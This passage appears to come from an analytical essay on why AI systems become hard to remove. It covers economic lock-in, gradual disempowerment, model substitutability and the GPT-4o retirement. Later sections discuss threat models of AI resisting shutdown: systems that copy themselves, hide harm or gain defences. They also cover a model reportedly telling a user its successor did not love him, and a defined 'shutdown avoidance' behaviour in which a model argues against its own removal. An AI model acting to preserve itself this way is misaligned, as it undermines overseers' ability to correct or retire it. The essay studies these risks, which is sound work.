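Arthur's model is about competing products, whereas the hospital's only alternative to AI may be its clerks. The model fits this case if each adoption of AI also makes clerks less valuable. Suppose a cautious hospital gets a value of 10 from clerks and 8 from AI. Each hospital that adopts AI adds 1 to the value of AI and subtracts 1 from the value of clerks, because fewer colleges train them and fewer agencies supply them. After two adoptions, AI is worth 10 and clerks are worth 8, so the cautious hospital adopts AI too. After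 ten, AI is worth 18 and clerks are worth nothing. Doing without AI was better by 2 at the start and is now worse by 18. If a court then banned the system, the hospitals would not regain the 10 they once got from clerks until somebody had trained new ones.

This second kind of lock-in is the more serious one for removal, because it is dependence on the function.

### How dependence on AI forms

Companies usually start adopting AI systems because of competition. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies which insist on strict human oversight will lose ground to those that let AI systems decide more. An employer needs years to train an expert but can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Employers must also meet minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions for human workers, and they face few equivalent costs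 for AI systems.

Users then invest in the system. The hospital connects it to the pharmacy, rewrites its procedures and trains staff to work with it. If the system is removed, the hospital loses much of the money it spent on these changes.

After that, the alternatives disappear. *When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) describes a cycle in which efficiency gains lead firms to adopt a technology, their workers lose skills, and the firms rely on the technology still more. The loss can begin before adoption. Kulveit and colleagues point out that when people expect machines to take over a task, they have less reason to learn it, and employers have less reason to teach it. If school-leavers expect hospitals to stop hiring clerks, they train for something else. The hospital then can't fill its vacancies, so it buys the AI system earlier than it otherwise would.

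Finally, some people come to have an interest in keeping the system. Jedlička imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc made up of AI companies, their employees, and the service firms and infrastructure providers whose income depends on AI. The bloc would have money and votes. Kulveit and colleagues cite the precedent of tobacco companies, which spent decades using their money to influence both government policy and public attitudes to smoking.

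In an invented example of how these changes affect the decision, keeping the hospital's system for a year still does 24 units of harm.

| Stage | p | D | E | Harm prevented | Price | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial, with the clerks still at work | 1 | 2 | 0 | 24 | 2 | Remove |
| After investment in links and training | 1 | 12 | 0 | 24 | 12 | Remove |
| After the clerks have left | 1 | 30 | 0 | 24 | 30 | Keep |
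| After supporters have organised | 0.8 | 30 | 5 | 19.2 | 35 | Keep |
| The same, with a fallback | 0.8 | 10 | 5 | 19.2 | 15 | Remove |

In the last two rows, p falls and E rises although the system has not changed. The system's supporters may go to court to block its removal, and defeating them takes time and money. Dependence can therefore make an attempt less likely to succeed, even when the off switch works. The fallback still changes the decision, but by a much smaller margin than before the supporters organised.

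The order of the stages can vary, and a user may stop at any of them. A company that uses AI to polish its newsletters might never get past the first stage.

In *Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues believe that this process is already under way for individuals, societies and nations. By "AI lock-in" they mean relying on AI so heavily that people lose skills and can no longer manage well on their own. This is mostly dependence on the function AI performs, whereas economists usually use "lock-in" for attachment to one technology when another is available.

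Kim and colleagues are particularly worried about AI becoming unavailable when nobody has decided to remove it, for example because a service fails or a conflict cuts a country off from its supplier. The hospital's managers can postpone a planned removal until they have hired clerks, but an outage could come before they have hired any. A country might therefore incur the whole of D when it is least able to bear it. Kim and colleagues make this case through detailed scenarios, which range from one person's fading skills to the failure of national infrastructure. Scenarios are good for finding weak points, but they can't establish how likely such a failure is or how far the process has already gone.

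### Controllers who know they should act

A working switch and a clear warning may not be enough to get an AI system shut down. Barrett and colleagues examined this possibility with System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method engineers use to look for hazards in safety-critical systems. The method treats safety as a problem of control. A controller sends commands to a process and receives information back, much as a driver steers a car and watches the road. Analysts list the losses they want to avoid, diagram how the system is controlled, and look for dangerous commands. A command can be dangerous because it is never given, is given when it isn't needed, comes at the wrong time, or lasts too long or not long enough. Finally, the analysts ask why each of these might happen.

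Barrett and colleagues applied the method to controllers, the people in charge of a process that includes an AI system. In many of their scenarios, the controllers misunderstand the system, or the system ignores their commands. In one scenario, though, the controllers recognise that they should take the system offline or restrict it but are unwilling to. They describe economic, operational, political and psychological reasons for this unwillingness. The table adds an example of each from the hospital and applies the test of imagining a free and equal substitute.

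| Reason | Why the controllers don't act | At the hospital | Would the substitute help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | The organisation needs the system for revenue or to keep up with competitors | Paying clerks again would put the budget into deficit | Yes |
| Operational | Taking the system offline would disrupt an essential service | Nobody could assign beds tonight | Yes |
| Political | Powerful people have invested in AI and oppose limits on it | A major donor owns shares in the supplier | Probably not |
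| Psychological | The decision-makers have committed money and reputation to the project | The director who bought the system would have to admit a mistake | Not much |

The economic and operational reasons are therefore cases of dependence. The other two reasons could remain even if the hospital had a perfect fallback. The director might still prefer to believe that the system's mistakes are rare, and a fallback wouldn't make it easier for her to admit that they aren't. Giving the decision to somebody who had no part in the purchase would probably help more.

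In a related scenario, people relax safety rules after a period without accidents, although the good record may have been luck. People may give up fallbacks for the same reason. A hospital that has paid two clerks for three years to practise working by hand, and has never needed them to do so, will be tempted to stop paying them.

The analysis establishes that a removal can fail even when every technical component works, so an engineer who tests only the off switch will miss this kind of failure. It can't show how common such failures are, because Barrett and colleagues did not count incidents. They wrote their scenarios as prompts for safety analysts, and their worked example is an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to look for bomb threats in chat messages.

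### Gradual disempowerment

The controllers in that scenario still have the authority to act. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people in general might lose that authority without any AI system seizing power.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and these institutions also depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, though it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

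If AI systems do most of the work, institutions will need people less. The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, whose government is funded largely by income such as oil revenue. Because it doesn't depend on taxing its citizens, it has less reason to give them a say. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a government funded by taxes from AI companies would behave the same way, and that an automated police force would remove revolt as a last resort.

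As society depends more on AI, removing it would cause a greater loss, and fewer people can insist on its removal. When clerks ran a hospital's rota, they could halt the hospital's work by walking out, so the managers had to listen to them. Once an AI system runs the rota, the clerks lose that power, even though they are among the people most likely to want the system gone.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on the government to restrain companies, or on voters to restrain the government, can move the problem somewhere else. For example, if the state taxes AI profits to pay an income to everyone who has lost a job, those people can eat, but they depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. Limits on the use of AI mean giving up something valuable. The more valuable it is, the more companies will try to get around the limits, and countries without limits may become the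 richest and most powerful. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard limits as stopgaps. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

The process might also be pleasant at first. Kulveit and colleagues sketch a simplified future in which wages rise while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. If that happened, people would be earning more because of AI in the years when they could most easily refuse it. This would worsen Collingridge's dilemma, because the early signs would be misleading as well as incomplete.

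Ordinary economics is enough to support the claim that heavy reliance makes AI expensive to remove. The larger claim, that people could permanently lose the power to remove it, holds only if AI outperforms people at nearly all kinds of work, including governing, and every attempt at correction fails or backfires. The support for this claim consists of reasoning and historical parallels. Rentier states are a helpful parallel for governments that depend less on their citizens, but they still need human soldiers and officials, so they don't show what would happen if a government didn't depend on its citizens at all. Kulveit and colleagues themselves call for ways to measure human influence, such as the share of major company decisions that AI systems make.

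Sienicki and Sienicki argue that handing decisions to AI does not permanently disempower people as long as they keep the right to decide, have something to replace the system with, and have institutions that can change the arrangement. A hospital without clerks is in trouble, but it can train new ones if somebody is willing to pay for the training and wait. To show that the loss is permanent, one would have to explain why nobody will ever be willing to do that.

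### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička doubts that people would stay passive for so long. He criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh for describing a society that moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that every feedback loop in both scenarios makes matters worse, whereas people in real societies also notice problems and push back.

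Jedlička points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and to the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers attacked threshing machines. Unions in the creative industries have already bargained and gone on strike over the use of AI, and the Writers Guild of America demanded protective rules in 2023. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising than the Luddites were. He also cites psychological research on reactance, the urge to recover a freedom that somebody seems to be taking away. People who feel that AI systems are running their lives may turn against the systems for that reason alone.

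Jedlička also expects the European Union, with its tradition of protecting workers, and China, where the Communist Party keeps tight control of the economy, to follow different paths from the United States. He thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives.

The criticism is strong against the claim that disempowerment would be global and permanent, because that would require every society to follow much the same path and every revolt to fail. It also suggests, a little unfairly, that the gradual scenarios contain no corrective forces. Kulveit and colleagues consider governments, voters and cultural norms as checks, and give reasons to expect them to fail. But they say little about organised conflict except that AI-assisted security forces could suppress it, which is a real gap.

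Jedlička's objection is much weaker against the simpler claim that dependence makes removal disruptive. A successful protest can change the managers' minds, but someone would still have to assign beds that night. Jedlička counts path dependence and lock-in among the forces that will shape AI's future, and the AI-loyalist bloc he describes would make removal harder. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted them, and the clerks who once assigned beds would have left by then.

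The timing of the opposition therefore matters a lot. The Luddites acted early, while people still knew how to weave by hand. According to Jedlička, the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. Today's workers have the most bargaining power while their employers still need them, which is also when doing without AI is easiest. A union contract that keeps people doing the work also preserves the ability to do it without AI, even if the union signed it only to protect jobs.

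## The view that AI systems are easy to replace

Many uses of AI differ greatly from the hospital's. In a hypothetical case, a travel agency uses a hosted model to draft replies to customers, and the supplier announces that it will retire the model in six months. A programmer switches the agency's software to a newer model, spends two weeks correcting prompts and checking sample replies, and then returns to other work. The old model doesn't interfere with the switch, and customers don't notice it.

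People who think AI systems are easy to replace believe that most current uses are like the agency's. In the removal rule, p is close to 1, E is close to 0, and D is about two weeks of a programmer's pay.

Routine retirement gives this view some support. Suppliers retire proprietary models about once a year, so a firm that has built products on them for three years has probably switched models about three times and has its tests ready for the next switch. But retirement is a mild form of removal, because the supplier usually gives notice and offers a successor that works through the same interface. A suspension, like that of Claude Fable 5 in 2026, may leave no time for testing. Switching between one supplier's models is also easier than switching to a competitor's.

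### Rivals that are almost level

A competitor's model is a good substitute only if it does the work about as well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index of ability, and used it to measure how long each model stayed at the top. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Another 17 models took the lead between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. The leaders' scores are also close. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.29 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.00, a difference many times smaller than the uncertainty in each score.

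The seven-week figure exaggerates how often the best supplier changes, because it counts models rather than companies. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until OpenAI's own o1 overtook it and led for another 98, so the company stayed ahead for at least 194 days. Epoch AI also counts every increase as a new lead, however small. But when a lead is too small to measure, the two models are about equally able, which helps a customer who needs a replacement.

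Some of the substitutes are open-weight models. Epoch AI found that the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. A customer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has a fallback that no supplier can retire. But the developer can't recall the model either, so running it locally makes the customer less dependent on suppliers and the model harder to remove. Customers who lost access to American suppliers might fall further behind, since Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

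### What customers do

OpenRouter, a marketplace with over a million users, offers one standard interface to hundreds of AI models. Developers who use it can switch models without rewriting the code that connects to them, and can set one model as the fallback for another. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) analysed daily use of 249 models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025.

Customers adopted better models quickly. Use jumped after each of three major releases and settled within a few weeks. Many apps also used several models at once, which economists call multi-homing. In two popular programming apps, Cline and Roo Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most used model and Gemini 2.5 Pro came second, but several others also accounted for a substantial share of use. Two chat apps also used a mix of models. If one of these models disappeared, the app's developers would already have a connection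 to another and some experience of how it behaves.

But people can take up a new model without giving up an old one. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, while use of competing models showed no obvious change. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Fradkin saw no clear fall in the use of any model chosen for comparison. The only obvious replacement was therefore of one Anthropic model by another. The data are also recorded by app, not by person, so an app whose users each stick to one model would look the same as an app whose users switch freely.

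Some customers kept paying more for a model that did worse on a standard test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) and scored 60.4% on a programming benchmark, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had strengths the benchmark missed, or that customers stayed because of its brand or its close fit with their programming tools. Only the fit with their tools is clearly a switching cost, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

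The study is early and covers only part of the market. OpenRouter attracts a disproportionate number of programming and role-playing apps, and its records exclude people who use ChatGPT directly. Its customers have also chosen a service designed to make switching easy, so they probably switch more readily than a typical business.

### When moving doesn't pay

A firm can be right to keep its current AI model even when a better one is available. Suppose a rival's model is worth 3 units a month more to the firm, and switching costs 30 units. The firm would need 30 ÷ 3 = 10 months to recover that cost. If its current supplier catches up after two months, switching will have gained the firm only 6 units, so it does better to wait.

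Whether moving pays depends on how long the firm's own supplier stays behind. Suppose a third company takes the lead after two months but the firm's supplier never catches up. The rival is still worth 3 a month more than the firm's present model, so moving still pays for itself after 10 months. Epoch AI's seven-week median doesn't measure how long a supplier stays behind, but the longest leads in its data give some idea. The table combines those leads with the invented values of 3 and 30.

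| How long the supplier stays behind | Gain from moving | Switching cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 6 | 30 | Stay |
| 194 days, as when o1-mini and then o1 led | 19 | 30 | Stay |
| 352 days, as when GPT-4 led | 35 | 30 | Move |

Even in the last case the gain is small, and nobody could have known in March 2023 that GPT-4 would lead for so long. Fast turnover therefore makes models interchangeable but can still keep a customer from switching.

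Multi-homing lowers the cost of each move. Suppose the firm spends 12 on a connection and a set of tests that work with any model, after which each move costs only 2. Moving to a model with a two-month lead is still worth 6, so the firm gains 4 per move and recovers the 12 after three moves.

A firm that keeps its model because switching doesn't pay may still be able to switch easily. If a regulator ordered it to give up the model, it would lose 30 once and then carry on with another model about as good. Low switching rates are therefore poor evidence of a large D, since they may only show that the models are too similar for switching to be worthwhile.

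### Owning the code and renting the model

*The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) applies a similar argument to business software. Most firms buy software for jobs such as accounting because writing their own has been too expensive, but AI agents that write code make it cheaper. In early 2026, investors expected so many firms to build their own software that an index of software companies' shares fell by about 25% in three months.

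Klotz thinks that expectation is overstated for most kinds of software, but argues that firms that do build will trade one kind of dependence for a milder one. A firm that wants to leave a bought application may have to extract its data from the vendor's format, rebuild the links to other programs, and retrain staff whose routines follow the vendor's design. A firm that builds with AI owns its code but depends on companies that supply models and computing power. Several companies sell comparable models, and the firm keeps its code when it changes supplier. An accounting program it has already built, for example, will still work if a different model writes the next update.

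The argument is plausible, but Klotz does not measure what switching costs in either case. Part of the paper also weakens the argument. Klotz expects firms to build up prompt libraries, ways of checking AI output, and experience of managing AI, all of which competitors would find hard to copy. Some of these, especially the prompts, would also be hard for the firm itself to transfer to another model.

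Dependence is also least likely to be mild where a failed removal would do the most harm. Rules for finance, critical infrastructure and medical devices require certification and documentation that established vendors have spent years preparing. Klotz therefore expects firms to keep buying most regulated and critical systems. The travel agency could use an AI agent to write its own booking software, but the hospital would have much more trouble replacing its drug-ordering system that way.

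### What ties work to one model

*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* describes how the dependence that Klotz considers mild could become severe, a result it calls "software production lock-in". An organisation that writes software with agents may fit its workflows, tests, stored knowledge and technical interfaces to one model or platform. Each adjustment makes the agents more useful but adds to the work of switching to a different model or platform.

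Suppose an insurer's coding agent has maintained its claims software for two years. The agent works from thousands of stored notes about why earlier programmers, both human and AI, made their choices. Its instructions refer to tools that only its supplier offers. The insurer's tests catch the mistakes this model tends to make but may miss a new model's mistakes. To change supplier, the insurer has to convert the notes, replace the tools, and write new tests before it can trust the results. If regulators approved the process with the old model, it may also need a new approval. If all this raises the switching cost from 30 to 90, a rival worth 3 a month more would take 30 months to repay it.

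Studies of cloud computing cited in the paper found that proprietary interfaces and the difficulty of moving data and programs between services are a main cause of lock-in. A legal right to change cloud provider may lower such barriers, but the insurer would still have to rewrite its tests. The paper's argument, like Klotz's, is conceptual. It explains how lock-in can arise but doesn't measure how many organisations are locked in or how much leaving would cost them.

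The two papers are compatible, because a coding model may be easier to leave than a large bought application and still become harder to leave every year. How fast that happens depends partly on the customer. If the insurer keeps its notes and specifications in ordinary files that any agent can read, it loses less of its investment when it changes supplier. This may be less convenient, because the supplier's tools usually work best with its own storage.

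### Time to adjust

Interchangeable models reduce dependence on a particular product. The case for optimism about dependence on the function AI performs rests on how slowly organisations adopt AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in control. An advance in AI methods affects society only after somebody turns it into a product, people adopt the product, and organisations change to suit it. Each stage takes time, however fast the methods improve.

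Organisations adopt AI most slowly where mistakes are most serious. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. There are good reasons for caution. The health-software company Epic made a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It appeared accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors often do because they suspect sepsis.

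General use was also light. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If dependence grows this slowly, hospitals can discover a system's faults while they still employ the clerks, and Collingridge thought a technology was easiest to control at that stage.

In a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor add that they would expect gradual effects even if AI systems began improving themselves, because many of the limits on a system's power lie outside it. They apply this reasoning to resistance too, arguing that people can keep AI under control without first giving it the right goals, and that controlling it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". This directly challenges MIRI's view, but only for the period Narayanan and Kapoor think they can foresee.

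The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, and that Narayanan and Kapoor had studied the most cautious. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training before it installs a sepsis detector, but a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone. The reply cites one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which use of AI among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In software development, Klotz cites an analysis of more than 129,000 public programming projects, which found that 16% to 23% had adopted coding agents within months of their general release.

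These figures count people and projects that use AI at all, whereas the share of working hours measures how much they use it, so both sides can be right. A doctor who occasionally checks a treatment plan with a chatbot could use a different chatbot or ask a colleague, and so depends on AI far less than a hospital that has lost its clerks. But managers may not know about such use, so a hospital could practise working without its official AI system and never find out how many of its doctors had privately relied on another.

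Technology that is adopted slowly can also be slow to remove. Electric power took nearly 40 years to raise productivity noticeably, because factories benefited fully only after their owners had rearranged them around it. A rearranged factory could not easily return to steam. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor mention that air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the 20th century, despite the enormous costs of failing to modernise. They use the example to show that institutions adopt new technology slowly, but it also shows that institutions are slow to give up technology they already use. A hospital that needs 20 years to build its work around AI could use that time to prepare for losing it, but may then need many years to change back.

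### A change of supplier leaves the function in place

An app that switches automatically among four models can keep working if it loses any one of them, but this doesn't show whether the work could continue without AI.

Good substitutes may even encourage people to give up working by hand. Suppose a firm would lose 100 if AI became unavailable for a long period, and can prevent that loss by keeping trained clerks on standby for 3 a year. Each year, each supplier has a 5% chance of failing, and every AI system has a separate 1% chance of becoming unusable for the work at the same time. With one supplier and without the clerks, the firm would expect to lose about 6 a year, so the clerks are worth keeping.

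Suppose the firm connects its software to three suppliers whose failures are independent. The chance that all three fail in the same year is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about one in 8,000, so nearly all the remaining risk is the 1% they have in common. The expected loss falls to about 1 a year, and the firm saves money by letting the clerks go. It is now much less likely to lose its AI, but if it does, it loses the full 100. Its competitors will have made the same calculation, so they will be looking for clerks at the same time.

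## The view that resistance and dependence strengthen each other

A system could be both useful and hard to stop, unlike the student's program, which nobody needed, or the hospital's system, which stopped whenever its managers told it to. People who rely on a system may protect it and give it more time, and a system that influences people may lead them to rely on it more. If so, resistance and dependence together are worse than either alone.

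### Six ways to be hard to unplug

Officials at the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office once asked whether people could just unplug an AI system that became too dangerous. In response, Sourbut's *Can't we just unplug it?* lists six properties that make a system hard to unplug, whatever its motives. Any one of them may be enough. The last column of the table applies the two tests, the first by supposing an equally useful system that accepts removal, and the second by supposing a free, equal substitute.

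| Property | How it makes unplugging hard | Sourbut's mitigation | Result of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | The system gains power before anyone can react | Anticipate the danger and build cautiously; faster shutdown mechanisms help a little | Resistance |
| Imperceptibility | Nobody notices its growing power or harmful aims | Research into how models work inside; limits on high-impact uses of systems nobody can explain | Resistance if the system hides the harm, otherwise neither |
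| Robustness | It has no single point of failure | Unclear | Resistance |
| Dependence | Removing it damages other things people value | Avoid relying on unproven systems, or plan how to relieve the damage | Dependence |
| Defence | Weapons, hacking, propaganda or legal protection shield it | No obvious technical answer; better security, smaller weapons stockpiles and defences against new pathogens would help | Resistance, unless its users supply the defence |
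| Expansion | It copies itself or grows | Protect the resources it would use; license and monitor computing power | Resistance |

Imperceptibility is hard to classify as either resistance or dependence. If nobody notices the harm a system does, nobody orders it to stop, so even an obedient system stays in place and even a free substitute goes unused. People make the wrong decision because they underestimate H, the monthly harm of keeping the system.

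Sourbut singles out expansion because it often produces the other properties. For example, a program that copies itself becomes more robust, and a product that spreads into new kinds of work gains new dependants.

He expected people to feel the effects of dependence first. He thought pressure to keep a system running might come as much from emotional dependence and misplaced concern for the system's welfare as from economic dependence. He therefore saw large risks in letting people regard AI systems as pets, friends or partners. He added, however, that nobody knows whether concern for their welfare is misplaced. He expected imperceptibility, defence and expansion to arrive mostly later, with general AI systems that understand their own situation. But developers already have commercial reasons to make systems fast, robust and widely used.

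### How a model's manner could protect it

Suppose a developer trains a chat model partly on users' ratings. Users rate warm, agreeable replies highly, so training makes the model warmer. Some users start confiding in it and come to prefer it to other models. When the developer tries to retire it, these users protest or cancel their subscriptions, and the developer keeps the model. This is still dependence on a product, but the model's behaviour helped to create it.

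There is some evidence that an AI's manner can make users attached to it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which people who found a companion AI more human-like and more personal also tended to be more attached to it. OpenAI noticed something similar while testing GPT-4o's voice mode, when one user told the model, "This is our last day together". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to oppose its retirement.

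### GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days.

In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers thought the new version felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial liked it.

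The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, and the removal lasted. OpenAI controlled the model, and users got back a version they already knew.

The next removal went differently. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT with no notice period (Willison, 2025). In a Reddit post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, a user said that GPT-4o "wasn't just a tool for me" and had helped with anxiety and depression. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) describes how complaints filled a question-and-answer session with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He promised to bring the model back for Plus subscribers and to give "plenty of notice" before any later retirement.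 By 12 August, all paying users could choose GPT-4o again.

Wu recounts that in September, after GPT-4o's return, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model even if the user had selected GPT-4o. In November, a member of OpenAI's technical staff wrote that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon.

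On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models offered more warmth and more control over tone. That share could still be a lot of people, since 0.1% of the 500 million weekly users reported in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* in April 2025 is 500,000.

Users protested again (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but this time OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirmed the retirement on the planned date. According to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), campaigners disputed the 0.1% figure, objecting that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically for months and that free users could not select GPT-4o. Both objections are reasonable, because the figure measures how many people chose the model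 under those conditions, which may be fewer than would have missed it.

In October 2026, a petition to keep GPT-4o had 23,930 signatures. By then, only developers could still use the model, through OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI has since scheduled the remaining general-purpose versions for shutdown on 14 January 2027.

### What the protests were about

Two studies of posts with the hashtag #keep4o suggest some reasons people objected. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks, and 6.3% did both. Posts that complained of losing a choice were more likely than others to use the language of rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but were not clearly more likely to express grief.

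Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026 and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to classify them. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equal alternative. A post could count in two categories.

Attachment was therefore a common motive but not the only one, and how common it was depended on whom researchers studied. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found attachment in 58 of 74 Japanese posts but in 29 of 76 English ones. None of these samples represents GPT-4o's users in general. Lai's posts came from just 381 accounts, and the accounts in Wu's study averaged almost ten posts each.

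It is also hard to tell how far attachment caused OpenAI to reverse the August removal. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes Altman saying that people's attachment to AI models "feels different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology. But when he called the sudden removal a mistake, he referred to users who depended on the old models in their workflows. A longer notice period might have satisfied many of them.

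Wu found that posting peaked around the February retirement, yet OpenAI did not reverse its decision. The main differences from August were that users had two weeks' notice, OpenAI had changed its newer models to suit them, and most had already moved. The case supports the claim that attachment can delay a removal, since GPT-4o gained about six months, but attachment did not stop OpenAI from retiring it once fewer people would be affected.

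One lawsuit alleges that the model itself strengthened a user's attachment. *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire "Reckless" Model Linked to Deaths* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes Austin Gordon, who stopped using ChatGPT for several days when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. According to transcripts in his family's lawsuit, the restored GPT-4o told him that it too had "felt the break" and that GPT-5 did not love him as it did. Gordon later died by suicide. If the transcripts are accurate, the model was discouraging a user from accepting its replacement. But the exchange took place after OpenAI had restored GPT-4o, so it can't help explain that decision, and one conversation isn't enough to establish how often the model wrote such things.

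The campaign could also have turned dependence into resistance. QbitAI reports that in July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights, or at least to promise not to delete them. OpenAI had not responded by October. If it published the weights, nobody could recall the model, even if it proved more harmful than its supporters believe.

### How reliance gives a system time

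When people discover that a system is misbehaving, those who rely on it need time to prepare for losing it. Meanwhile, the system keeps running. If it can copy itself or gain access to more machines, it may be harder to stop by the time they are ready.

Suppose the hospital's system turns out to be dangerous. As before, H is 2 and N is 12. At first, the chance of success p is 0.9, the loss to dependants D is 25, and the loss from forcing the stop E is 3. Removal would prevent a loss of 21.6 but cause a loss of 28, so the managers wait and train clerks, which reduces D by 3 a month.

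If p stays at 0.9, removal becomes worthwhile after three months, when the price has fallen to 19. If the system spreads and p falls by 0.1 a month, removal never becomes worthwhile, even though the hospital trains its clerks on schedule. It would prevent only 14.4 at a price of 19 after three months, and 7.2 at a price of 10 after six. If p fell by only 0.05 a month, removal would become worthwhile after four months, when it would prevent 16.8 at a price of 16.

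The managers went wrong partly because they looked only a year ahead. Over 16 months, removing the system at the start would have prevented 28.8 at a cost of 28. Delaying removal can therefore be a bad choice when a system spreads, even if the same delay would make sense for an obedient one.

GPT-4o is evidence of the delay but not of a system taking advantage of it. OpenAI kept control of the model throughout the extra six months and retired it on the date it chose. The delay may have led to further harm to users. Harrison Dupré counts nearly a dozen lawsuits that connect the model to delusions, self-harm or deaths, though these are allegations, and some of the alleged harm happened before August 2025.

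### When removal needs the system's help

To remove a system from a large organisation, staff have to find out where it runs, cancel its passwords, tell colleagues what to use instead, and check that it has gone. Suppose the hospital uses its AI system to monitor the network, manage passwords and send messages to staff. If the managers switch it off first, they lose the tools they need for the other steps, but if they leave it on until last, they have to trust its list of the machines it runs on.

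With an obedient system, this increases E. With a system that resists, it can also reduce p, because the system may be able to return if a single machine is missing from the list. Sourbut makes a similar point about weapons, which a system doesn't need to seize if people have already put it in charge of them. A separate monitoring tool, a spare administrator account and a printed telephone list would help, and would cost much less than a fallback for all the hospital's work.

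The managers may also ask the system for advice about replacing it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) defines a form of shutdown avoidance in which a model argues against removing itself or another AI tool by citing the risks of switching, money already spent, the loss of institutional memory, or users' dependence. An honest adviser might raise the same points, and at this hospital some of them would be true. The managers therefore can't detect resistance just by checking whether the advice is accurate. They need a second assessment from someone who doesn't rely on the system to produce it.

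This definition is for use in tests and doesn't establish that models behave this way in ordinary use. The argument that a system may have to help with its own removal rests mainly on reasoning about how organisations work, and it applies only where people have given one system several of the jobs that removal requires.

### Anthropic's retirement commitments

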